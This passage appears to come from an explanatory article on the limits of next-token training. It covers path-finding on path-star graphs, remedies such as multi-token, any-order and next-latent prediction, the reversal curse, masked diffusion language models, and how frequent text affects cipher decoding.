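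During generation, a wrong choice between "a" and "an" stays in the text. Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains models on their own outputs, may encourage more planning. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned models give this idea mixed support. The tuned models did better on Maar and colleagues' rhyming measures, and in the Qwen family they were better at choosing "is" before "1". But among Qwen models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the base versions were slightly better at predicting "an". Hanna and Ameisen attribute these differences to the training data, since the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises, while the article task is closer to ordinary text.

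## A path-finding task that next-token training fails to teach

In most of the couplet experiments, a model that hadn't planned ahead could still find a rhyme near the end of the line. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task where planning late doesn't work. The model has to write a path through a graph, and it can get the first step right only by luck or by working out the rest of the path beforehand.

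A path-star graph has a centre from which several separate paths lead outwards. This one has two paths, with four nodes on each, counting the centre:

- K → R → B → T
- K → M → H → G

The prompt lists the connections in random order, with the node nearer the centre first in each pair, and then gives the start and the goal. For this graph, it might be "H G, K R, B T, M H, R B, K M, start K, goal G". The correct answer is K M H G. Every graph has new random labels, so the label M doesn't indicate where its path leads.

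A model could search outwards along every path from K, but working backwards from G is simpler because only one connection leads into each node. H leads to G, M leads to H, and K leads to M. Reversing that sequence gives the path from K to G.

### How the revealed answer becomes a shortcut

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each node after reading the true earlier nodes:

| Revealed part of the answer | Node to predict | Easiest way to find it |
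|---|---|---|
| K | M | Trace the path back from G |
| K M | H | Copy the node that follows M in the list |
| K M H | G | Copy the node that follows H in the list |

Copying doesn't work at K, because two connections start there, but it works at every later step, whether or not the model knows where the path ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. Attention heads like the pair that continues A B C A B with C can do the copying, so the model learns it early in training. The loss at H and G then drops close to zero, leaving almost no training signal from those nodes. Only the prediction of M can still train the model to trace paths backwards.

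A model that copies perfectly but guesses between R and M has a loss of ln 2 (0.693 nats) at the first step and zero at the other two, for an average of 0.231 nats. With 20 nodes per path, the average falls to 0.036 nats, although the model still takes the wrong path half the time. An exact next-token predictor would solve the task, so the problem is that training doesn't find one.

### The argument for an exponential search

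To predict M from the prompt alone, the network has to chain several lookups. Suppose training has to find the right operation for each lookup among c candidates. The candidates might be "find this node in the list and return the token k places before it" for different values of k, only one of which is right. A chain of l lookups then has cˡ possible versions. With ten candidates per lookup, a chain of four has 10,000 versions and a chain of nineteen has 10¹⁹.

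A wrong lookup anywhere in the chain leads to an arbitrary node, so a procedure with one mistake predicts M no better than a procedure with several. The loss therefore doesn't fall until every lookup is correct, and the model has to search the combinations without guidance. If the model also had to predict H without seeing M, it could learn the lookup from G to H first and then add the next one.

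Bachmann and Nagarajan list several exceptions. Pretraining may already have taught the model to trace paths. Short paths leave few combinations to search, and with few enough connections a model can memorise every order in which the list might appear. A network biased towards repeating one operation at every step has to consider only c candidates instead of cˡ. This last exception is a problem for the argument, because tracing a path backwards does repeat the same lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this and say they have not given a formal proof. The exponential argument is a plausible explanation of the failure, but the evidence that the failure happens comes from experiments.

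### The failure in trained models

For each shape of graph, the researchers generated 200,000 training examples with labels drawn from 100 numbers, then tested on new graphs of the same shape. They used the pretrained GPT-2 Large, a smaller transformer trained from scratch, and Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. Training continued until the models got every training example right, which they managed on all but the graphs with 20 paths. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

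| Paths × nodes per path | Chance | Ordinary training | Cheat rate | Answer reversed | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 × 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 × 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 × 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, accuracy on new graphs with d paths was close to 1/d, the score from picking a path at random. The smaller transformer and Mamba did no better, so the failure isn't specific to attention.

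To measure the cheat, the researchers gave the model a random neighbour of the centre as the first step and let it continue. The model almost always followed that path to its end, even when it led away from the goal. But with 20 paths the cheat rate was zero, because the models had struggled to fit even the training data.

When the researchers supplied the correct first node, the smaller transformer completed paths of up to 40 nodes with high accuracy. The failure therefore differs from compounding errors, in which small mistakes accumulate over a long output.

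To test whether the first node would be easy to learn without the cheat, the researchers removed the rest of the answer and trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node. It still scored only 50.2% on graphs with two paths of five nodes each, and 18.9% on graphs with five such paths. The first node is therefore hard to learn on its own, and the cheat does harm by removing the training signal that later nodes could have provided.

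### Reversing or hiding the answer

If the model has to write the path backwards, as G H M K, each node leads into the node written before it. Next-token training then works almost perfectly, except for the two models trained from scratch on graphs with 20 paths. The model is still copying from a revealed answer, but in this direction copying solves the problem. The result shows that the networks can learn the necessary lookup from the next-token loss, but it does not show that they have learned to look ahead.

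Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the revealed answer with identical placeholders, both in training and when the model is used. The model has to predict M, H and G from the prompt alone, so it can't copy H from the connection that starts at M. Apart from G, the easiest node to find is now H, which is one lookup back from the goal. The causal mask prevents the position that predicts M from using the later position that predicts H. But both positions use the same parameters, so a lookup learned for H is also available for M. GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes first.

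This objective is also much harder, because the network must compute the whole path internally before it writes the first node. GPT-2 Large solved four of the six shapes, including two with ten-node paths. The smaller transformer solved only the easiest shape, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the models couldn't fit even the training examples.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version of the pattern in three-digit addition. A small transformer learned fastest when it wrote the digits of the sum in reverse, somewhat more slowly with the answer hidden, and slowest with ordinary training.

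### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction still reveals the answer during training but adds targets further ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer with several output layers, each predicting the token a fixed number of places ahead. At K, one output must predict M and another must predict H before M has been revealed. The trained model still writes one token at a time, using only the next-token output.

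On graphs with two paths of five nodes, predicting one extra token was enough to reach 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data the researchers used.

They then tested whether the extra targets help only by blocking the cheat. In their binary-tree task, every node on the way to the goal splits in two, so the last revealed node no longer determines the next. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger models, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so blocking the cheat can't be its only advantage. Huang and colleagues warn that a large enough next-token model might memorise every possible tree, because the number of trees is finite.

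Their explanation comes from a simplified two-layer transformer on graphs with two paths of three nodes. In the solution it should learn, the first layer attends to the goal, which comes just before the start node in these prompts. The second layer finds the goal in the list of connections and returns the node before it. The extra output takes its input directly from the first layer and has the goal as its target, so it trains that layer to attend to the goal.

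With next-token training alone, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second, which initially averages over all positions. The correct next node appears somewhere in the list, but never at the position just before the start node. For a ten-token prompt, the expected effect of attending more to the preceding position, measured by the probability of the correct node, is proportional to

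1/648 − 1/100 ≈ −0.0085

whereas for positions further back it is proportional to

1/648 + 1/400 ≈ 0.0040

Training therefore pushes attention away from the goal at first. The proof fixes several of the network's weights and trains the layers in sequence, so it doesn't describe how a full-size transformer learns.

A standard eight-layer transformer showed a similar contrast on graphs with five paths of five nodes. With ordinary training, it got 97% of training examples right but only 20% of new ones, and it attended mainly to the start node. When trained to predict three tokens, it got everything right and attended mainly to the goal. The researchers observed these attention patterns but did not alter them to test their effect.

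Huang and colleagues also tested two puzzles. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 60.27% to 64.93%. In the second puzzle, the model must find values for seven variables that make a logical formula true. Accuracy there rose much more, from 10.40% to 87.47%. Both puzzles resemble path-finding because the first tokens of an answer depend on the whole solution.

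### Training on every order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, changed the order of prediction instead of adding targets. They hid a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trained the model to restore them from the remaining tokens on either side. Over many examples, the model had to predict each part of the answer from every combination of the other parts. The trained model solved 100% of path-star problems with two paths, compared with 50% for next-token training.

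With reversed copies of the sequences added to next-token training, the model scored 49%. This form of backward training did not help it choose the first step when generating forwards.

This objective is much harder than next-token prediction. Kitouni and colleagues contrast predicting the next word with predicting the last word of a novel from little context, and suggest that training should start with easy predictions and gradually move to harder ones. Their evidence beyond puzzles concerns the reversal curse, a model's failure to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned.

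### Putting future goals into the text

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, edited the training data and left the model and the loss almost unchanged. In half of the examples, they copied a later part of the answer to an earlier point and enclosed it in special markers. The path in the example might become K [H] M H G. The model has to predict H before it sees M, and can then find M with a single lookup of the node that leads to H. The inserted text never includes the first node after the start, since that would give away the hard step.

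Fine-tuning on 200,000 examples with next-token training left a pretrained Llama model with one billion parameters at chance accuracy on every graph. With goals inserted into the training examples, the model solved graphs with 2, 5 and 20 paths of five nodes, even when it wrote the answer without stating a goal first. On graphs with two paths of ten nodes, it stayed at 50% without stating a goal but reached 91% when it first wrote its own. Mamba benefited less and remained at chance on graphs with 20 paths.

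The method also improved accuracy on written traces of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes. On the largest graphs, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% with normal generation and to 51% when the model wrote a goal first.

The results on children's stories were less favourable. When the researchers specified a sentence for the story to reach, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the method's stories over those from ordinary prompting 77% of the time. Without a specified goal, it chose the method's stories only 40% of the time. Thankaraj and colleagues attribute the lower figure mainly to the stories' endings and saw no loss of coherence.

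### Predicting the next hidden state

Teoh and colleagues tried next-latent prediction on path-star graphs. In this method, the model must also predict its own next hidden state. A small additional network makes that prediction without access to the list of connections. The hidden state after M must be usable to predict H, so the small network needs the relevant information to be in the hidden state at K already. Training therefore rewards the model for computing more of the path at K. After training, the small network can be removed, or kept to speed up generation by drafting several tokens for the main model to check.

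With 200,000 examples and 100 possible labels, as in the original experiment, this method solved nearly 100% of graphs with two paths of ten nodes, five paths of five nodes, and seven paths of seven nodes. None of the rival methods, including multi-token prediction, succeeded on all three types of graph. Teoh and colleagues note that some earlier successes had used only 50 labels and new graphs at every update. Whether a method appears to solve the task may therefore depend on how much data it needs.

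On Countdown, accuracy rose from 33.1% with next-token training to 58.7% with next-latent prediction looking eight steps ahead. Multi-token prediction reached 57.3% when it looked equally far ahead. With a single extra step, it reached only 39.2%, compared with 54.8% for next-latent prediction. Most of the arithmetic errors were in the last equation, where the model wrote a false sum to reach the target after making poor choices earlier.

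The largest test on ordinary text used models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages:

| Training | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks | Perplexity on similar text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 58.82% | 10.52 |
| Multi-token prediction, two extra tokens | 58.69% | 11.00 |
| Next-latent prediction, two steps | 59.21% | 10.88 |

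Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss, so both alternatives made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token. The gain from next-latent prediction was only 0.39 percentage points and varied across benchmarks. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions, which are a weak test of planning a long answer. Huang and colleagues cite larger gains from multi-token prediction on mathematics and code, and note that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 have adopted it.

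### When the graph is stored in the weights

Next-token training can succeed on almost the same problem if the graph never changes. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a single large path-star graph. Some training examples were single connections, in both directions. Others gave the end of a path as the prompt and the whole path as the answer. The prompt never listed the connections, so the models had to store them in their parameters. The researchers then tested the models on paths they had seen only as separate connections.

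On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, both a transformer and Mamba predicted these unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy. Guessing at random among the 10,000 paths would give 0.01% accuracy.

Two results count against the explanation that the cheat is harder to learn from memory, which would give the models time to learn the search from later nodes. The models didn't learn the nodes in reverse order, as GPT-2 Large had done with the answer hidden. They also succeeded when the researchers trained them on connections and first nodes alone, whereas that kind of training had left GPT-2 Large at chance in the original task.

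The difference lies in the learned lists of numbers that represent the nodes at the input. In these models, the lists for the first and last nodes of a path became similar. The model can then choose the neighbour of the centre whose list is most like the goal's, which takes one comparison instead of a chain of lookups. The lists became similar even when the models were trained only on single connections. When the researchers froze the lists at random values, the models failed.

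The method can't help with the original task, which reassigns the labels for every graph, so M has no lasting relationship to G. Facts about the world are more stable, so a language model might learn useful relationships between them from ordinary next-token training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that their evidence comes from artificial graphs and that results on similar reasoning in natural language have been mixed.

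### How far the result reaches

The path-star task is a counterexample to the idea that a network trained on next-token prediction will learn any task that has a simple solution within its abilities. It doesn't show that large language models can't plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test models as large as Llama 2, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

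The best evidence on larger models comes from Thankaraj and colleagues. With plain next-token training, a pretrained Llama model with three billion parameters solved graphs with two or five paths of five nodes each, where the one-billion-parameter version had scored at chance. The larger model still scored at chance on graphs with 20 paths and on graphs with two paths of ten nodes each. Thankaraj and colleagues suggest that pre-caching may improve with size. The larger model's pretraining may also have given it a better starting point, which is one of Bachmann and Nagarajan's exceptions.

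Ordinary training text is also more varied than the path-star data, which consists of 200,000 examples of one puzzle. It may include the same kind of problem with the solution worked out step by step, or with the conclusion stated first. Either could teach a model the lookups that it would have to discover on its own from the path-star data. The rhyme experiments on base models suggest that models do learn some preparation for later words from varied text.

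This kind of failure is most likely when an early choice depends on later text that is easy to predict once the choice is visible. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which Bob turns against a friend, Alex, and later confesses to being a double agent. With the betrayal and the confession in the context, the explanation that follows is easy to predict, so it teaches the model little about how to prepare a betrayal. They conjecture that a model trained this way would invent arbitrary twists and then improvise explanations for them. Nobody has tested this directly. Thankaraj and colleagues' experiment with children's stories offers little support for it, since training with future goals didn't improve unprompted stories. However, such simple stories may not need much planning.

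Later stages of training don't automatically fix the problem. If reinforcement learning rewards only a correct path, a model that copies well earns the reward whenever it guesses the first node correctly, so the reward still depends on that one choice and gives no credit for a partly correct search. A model that can write intermediate steps can more easily list the path backwards from the goal and then reverse it. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on such written steps, but doubt that anyone could supply them for a task as loosely structured as writing a story.

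## Facts learned in one direction and models trained in other orders

In the path-finding task, models learned to write the answer backwards but not forwards. The order in which a fact is stated during training also matters. After training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", a model may be able to describe Daphne Barrington but fail to name the film's director. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

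### Invented people and celebrity parents

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each written in 30 different ways. One set of 30 facts always gave the name before the description, and another always gave the description first. A third set gave both orders in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers then asked new questions about the first two sets. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

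| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the facts gave the name before the description, the models were no more likely to produce the correct name from the description than a random name. Changing the model size or training settings didn't help, and neither did increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples. Paraphrasing the facts also didn't help, because every paraphrase kept the original order.

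The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the celebrity child of each parent, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son.

This is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. But Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such further training, showed a similar gap.

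### Why the loss trains only one direction

If A comes before B in a text, next-token training raises P(A) and P(B | A). A question that mentions B and asks for A depends on P(A | B), which the loss includes only if B also comes before A somewhere in the training text.

The forward probabilities do imply an answer, by Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

Suppose only two names are possible and equally common. If the model gives the description a probability of 0.5 after "Daphne Barrington is" and 0.001 after "Uriah Hawthorne is", the director is Barrington with probability 0.5 / 0.501, or 0.998. A program could compute this by scoring both sentences, but ordinary generation instead uses the network's next-token probabilities after the description, which the forward sentence never trained.

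A small network can learn a fact in one direction without learning anything about the reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer left-to-right model whose relevant weights start at zero. Training on "A B" strengthens the weight from A to B but never changes the weight from B to A. The probability of B given A approaches one, while the probability of A given B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size.

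*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes the failure partly to the architecture. It argues that transformers are poor at binding concepts, which includes recognising that a name refers to the same thing in a question and in an answer, and it presents a modified design that can reverse facts. This is compatible with the explanation based on the loss, because a different network might learn the reverse prediction from the forward one even though the loss doesn't require it.

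Models seem able to learn inverse relations such as "parent" and "child". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which accuracy was nearly identical in both directions when the training data included both orders.

### Reversing a fact in the prompt

GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact of the form "A is B" when the fact is in its context window. The question comes after the fact, so the causal mask allows the model to attend to both A and B and copy A into its answer. GPT-4 has difficulty retrieving A from its parameters when only B is in the prompt.

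Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through further training. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. Further training could teach reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge.

### Reversal in newer models

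The gap is smaller for well-documented facts in recent models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse, among facts it could reproduce in their original context. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2.

When the models could choose from a list of answers, they did no worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. But a model could also use its forward knowledge to check which listed name leads to the description, so the multiple-choice results don't show that the models have stored the reverse association. Written reasoning could help in the same way if the model first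 generates possible names.

Some of these facts probably appear in both orders in the training data, so a small gap doesn't mean newer models can reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. Jeon and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on facts in a single order. Qwen-3.5 4B, a recent left-to-right model from Alibaba, answered 99% of questions about parents and children in the trained direction but only 3% in reverse.

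### Predicting any tokens from any others

Kitouni and colleagues trace the reversal curse to the fixed order of prediction. The chain rule can factorise the probability of a sequence of n tokens in any of n! orders. Exact probabilities would give the same result in every order, but a network trained on one order may be wrong in the others. They call this failure the factorization curse.

Their alternative is the objective that solved the two-path graphs, which hides a random share of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. For a text of two tokens, it maximises:

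½ [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂)] + ½ [ln P(x₁ | x₂) + ln P(x₂ | x₁)]

The term P(x₁ | x₂) trains the direction that next-token training leaves out.

The researchers compared the objectives on three tasks. In the first, models learned pairs of invented keys and values, each several tokens long, and had to recover one from the other. The second used biographies of 10,000 fictional people and asked for a birth date from a name, or the reverse. The third used real Wikipedia passages. The table gives accuracy in the forward and reverse directions:

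| Task | Next-token training | With reversed copies added | Random share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Names and birth dates | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 68% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14% / 4.3% | not given | 11% / 7.9% |

The reversed copies failed because they reversed the order of all the tokens, including those within names. A model trained on "Barrington Daphne" learns to write the surname first, but an ordinary answer starts with "Daphne". Hiding a fixed share of the tokens also worked poorly, with scores of 21% on the keys and 22% on the values. When the share is fixed, a long name may never be completely hidden, so the model can rely on the part that remains visible.

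The Wikipedia results were much better when the training questions could include the opposite question about a test fact. In that setting, the model trained with a random share of the text hidden reached 66% on forward questions and 46% on reverse questions, while the model trained on next-token prediction reached 28% and 6.2%.

The main drawback of this objective is slow learning. On the biographies, reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 updates, long after forward accuracy had levelled off. On the Wikipedia passages, accuracy was still rising in both directions after 300,000 updates. Kitouni and colleagues suggest that larger models may be necessary for realistic text.

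### Supplying the missing direction

A left-to-right model can learn the reverse direction if the training text includes it. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, placed a copy of each fact with some words hidden before the complete fact:

___ is B. A is B.

The model then learned to predict the complete sentence one token at a time, with its causal mask in place. Since B now appears before A, ordinary next-token training includes predicting A from B. Reverse accuracy rose from near zero to 99.5% on a synthetic dataset and reached 16.7% and 45.0% on two datasets in ordinary language. When the researchers never hid A, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three.

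The synthetic dataset had 20,000 facts, and all but 200 appeared in both directions. Despite the examples of reversal, the model trained with standard next-token prediction failed almost completely to reverse the remaining 200.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also found no sign that the successful models had merged the two directions into a single memory. The hidden states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't reliably distinguish these pairs from some pairs of different facts. The models may therefore store each direction separately, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection between them.

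Other remedies add text in the opposite order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards but kept names and other chosen phrases intact. This gave far better results on reversal tasks than standard training with the same total computation. They argue that larger collections of ordinary text don't solve the problem because many facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in the opposite order.

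Training on reversed text can also teach a model false facts, since "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply "Bob likes Alice". In one of Kitouni and colleagues' tests, a model trained on reversed sentences confused the two directions in 44% of cases. Adding markers around the reversed text removed these errors.

Models can already draw inferences from documents in their context, and Lampinen and Chaudhry use this ability instead of mechanical reversal. They have a model read the training documents and write out inferences from them, then add those inferences to the training data. This improved generalisation from further training.

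### How masked diffusion models train and write

Masked diffusion models use the objective that Kitouni and colleagues studied, at the scale of large language models. Diffusion models learn to undo damage to their training data, and masked diffusion damages text by hiding tokens. The first attempts to apply diffusion to text date from 2021, according to *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026). The models in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) include LLaDA, which has up to 100 billion parameters, and systems from Google and NVIDIA.

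Suppose that the training text is "Alice taught Bob to swim" and each word is one token. The training program first picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, then hides each token with probability t. With t = 0.4, it might produce:

___ taught Bob ___ swim

The model has no causal mask, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap. If it gives "Alice" a probability of 0.1 and "to" a probability of 0.9, the loss for this example is:

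(−ln 0.1 − ln 0.9) / 0.4 = 6.02 nats

Dividing by t compensates for the different numbers of hidden tokens. The program hides other words in other passes over the text. Any of the five tokens can be the target, with any combination of the other four visible, so this sentence contains 5 × 2⁴ = 80 different predictions, of which next-token training uses only five.

To write a sentence, the model starts with gaps and fills some of them in each pass, often choosing those where it is most confident:

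| Pass | What the model reads | Tokens it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ | taught |
| 2 | ___ taught ___ ___ ___ | to, swim |
| 3 | ___ taught ___ to swim | Alice, Bob |

The model needs only three passes for five tokens, but filling several gaps at once can cause errors. Suppose half the training texts say "Alice taught Bob to swim" and half say "Bob taught Alice to swim". In the third pass, each name has a probability of one half in each gap. If the model samples the two names independently, half its sentences will say that Alice taught Alice or Bob taught Bob. Filling one gap first and then predicting the other name from the result would avoid this.

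The basic method also never changes a token after placing it in a gap. Kuleshov and colleagues describe two solutions. One hides some of the filled-in tokens again so that the model can replace them. The other trains the model on text with random wrong words instead of gaps, which teaches it to correct words at any position.

### Reversal in diffusion models

Jeon and colleagues compared the two kinds of model after training them on facts in one order. T-REx is a dataset of facts about many kinds of entities, and the table gives accuracy in the trained and reverse directions:

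| Model | How it generates | Parent to child | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Masked diffusion | 76.7% / 48.3% | 92.3% / 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | 62.0% / 50.0% | 83.0% / 35.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.9% / 0.5% | 89.8% / 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | Left to right | 99.0% / 3.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% |

The diffusion models did much better in the reverse direction, although they often learned the trained direction less well. Dream started from a left-to-right model, which may explain its weaker result on T-REx.

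Random gaps alone don't fully explain the advantage. Training on "A is B" includes filling the gap in "___ is B", but the reverse question has the form "B is ___", with the gap on the other side. In Jeon and colleagues' one-layer model, the evidence that B provides for A in either sentence is:

attention from the gap to B × stored link from B to A

The stored link is the same wherever B appears, so strengthening it in one sentence can help in the other. But the attention depends on how the network represents positions, so the architecture affects how well the extra training transfers. When the researchers changed only the position representation, reverse accuracy on ten-token sequences ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%, while forward accuracy stayed above 98%.

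He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found that LLaDA's accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. After learning facts of the form "A's parent is B", it answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.00% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 46.73% of the time, and "Whose parent is B?" 24.92% of the time. But it scored only 24.45% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the first question. Much of the failure on the reversed questions is thus a more general difficulty with unfamiliar wording.

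The remedy from He and colleagues hides each name as a whole and adds some reversed facts and examples of inverse relations. It raised the two reverse scores by only 3.1 and 1.4 points.

### Choosing an order for a puzzle

In Sudoku, a solver usually starts with a cell where the clues leave only one possible digit. A left-to-right model that writes the solution row by row has to start with the top row, even if its digits depend on cells further down.

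The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a 2025 test by Kim and colleagues in which a masked diffusion model at first solved fewer than 7% of Sudoku puzzles. The same model solved about 90% when it filled the cells in a better order. It then did better than left-to-right models with seven times as many parameters, even though those models had been able to learn from solutions written in solving order.

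Training on every order also includes some very hard predictions. In "61 × 53 = 3233", a left-to-right model can get the last number by multiplying. A masked model is also trained to recover 61 and 53 from 3233, which requires factoring and becomes much harder with large numbers. According to the survey, if a conjecture from statistical physics holds, some gap-filling problems are computationally hard even when the same data is easy to predict in a suitable order.

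### Quality and speed in 2026

The largest of these comparisons of training cost comes from Cornell University and Amazon. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters. They measured how much computation diffusion models needed to predict text as well as left-to-right models. Most large diffusion models now write a block of tokens at a time, working from left to right between blocks and filling gaps within each one, so the researchers also varied the block size:

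| Diffusion model | Training computation compared with left to right |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The block models in the table also used a more efficient architecture. Without it, a model with blocks of 32 tokens needed 9.6 times as much computation. The extra computation falls as the blocks get smaller and the model comes closer to ordinary left-to-right prediction. An earlier estimate of 16 times came partly from scoring diffusion models on random orders that they don't use when generating text. Scored that way, Wang and colleagues' whole-sequence model needed 17.8 times as much computation.

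Diffusion models partly offset this disadvantage by generating text faster. Wang and colleagues cite developers' reports that open diffusion models are about 2.5 times as fast as left-to-right models with similar accuracy, and that commercial systems are up to ten times as fast. Comet's *Diffusion Language Models, From Scratch to Production* puts Google's DiffusionGemma at up to four times the speed of the left-to-right Gemma 4 model it was built from, with some loss of quality. Comet is a software vendor, and the developers' figures come from different systems, so this evidence doesn't establish a general speed advantage at equal quality.

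### Which limits depend on the order

Training in other orders lets a model learn to predict an earlier token from a later one, and generating in other orders lets it postpone a difficult token until it has more information. Block models can do this only within a block. If a name is in one block and its description is in the next, the model is never trained to predict the name from the description, so the original one-directional problem can return for facts that span blocks.

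Some limits don't depend on the order in which a model predicts tokens. A masked model can't use a clue outside its context window, and it would still have to guess the random bit in the earlier example. It also has no advantage on Lin and colleagues' logical formulas if the formula is visible and the whole solution is hidden, because predicting a different digit first is the same kind of problem.

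## When accuracy depends on how common the text is

GPT-4 solved one simple cipher and failed at an almost identical one, and the order of prediction can't explain the difference. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 3, "cat" becomes "fdw". In 2023, GPT-4 decoded 76% of test sentences with a shift of 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the difference to how often each shift appears in the training text. A shift of 3 is famous because Julius Caesar used it, while a shift of 2 is rare.

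McCoy and colleagues argue that a model trained to match the probabilities of Internet text should do better on common text, even when a task has only one correct answer. They predicted higher accuracy on common tasks and on tasks whose correct answer is likely text, and expected the probability of the input to matter less often. They claim that the less probable cases are harder for models, not that models are incapable of rare tasks.

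### How a prior can override the letters

Bayes' rule separates the two things that a decoder has to weigh:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well an answer fits the letters. The second, the prior, measures how common the answer is as text. If a decoder applies the cipher perfectly, the likelihood is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so the prior makes no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives wrong answers some likelihood, and then the prior can determine which answer is most probable.

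One test sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl". The cipher was rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places and which people use in online forums to hide spoilers. It turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". Suppose these are the only two candidates for the last word and the prior probability of "own" is 0.999. This number and the others below are invented.

| How well the model decodes | P(bjy given owl) | P(bjy given own) | Probability of "owl" |
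|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With slight errors | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.905 |
| With larger errors | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.087 |
| Not at all | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In the third row, the letters favour "owl" by 95 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 999 to 1, so the model will probably write "own", as GPT-4 did. If the message had ended in "own", the same errors would have had almost no effect, because the letters and the prior would both have favoured that word.

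In the last row, the letters provide no information, so the answer depends only on the prior. GPT-4's errors on rare shifts often resembled this case. For example, with a shift of 10, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be, that is the question".

McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem and don't claim that the network computes a likelihood and a prior separately. An exact next-token predictor would avoid the error if such messages were decoded correctly in its training text. The argument therefore depends on imperfect learning, which is most likely where examples are rare.

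### The experiments on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

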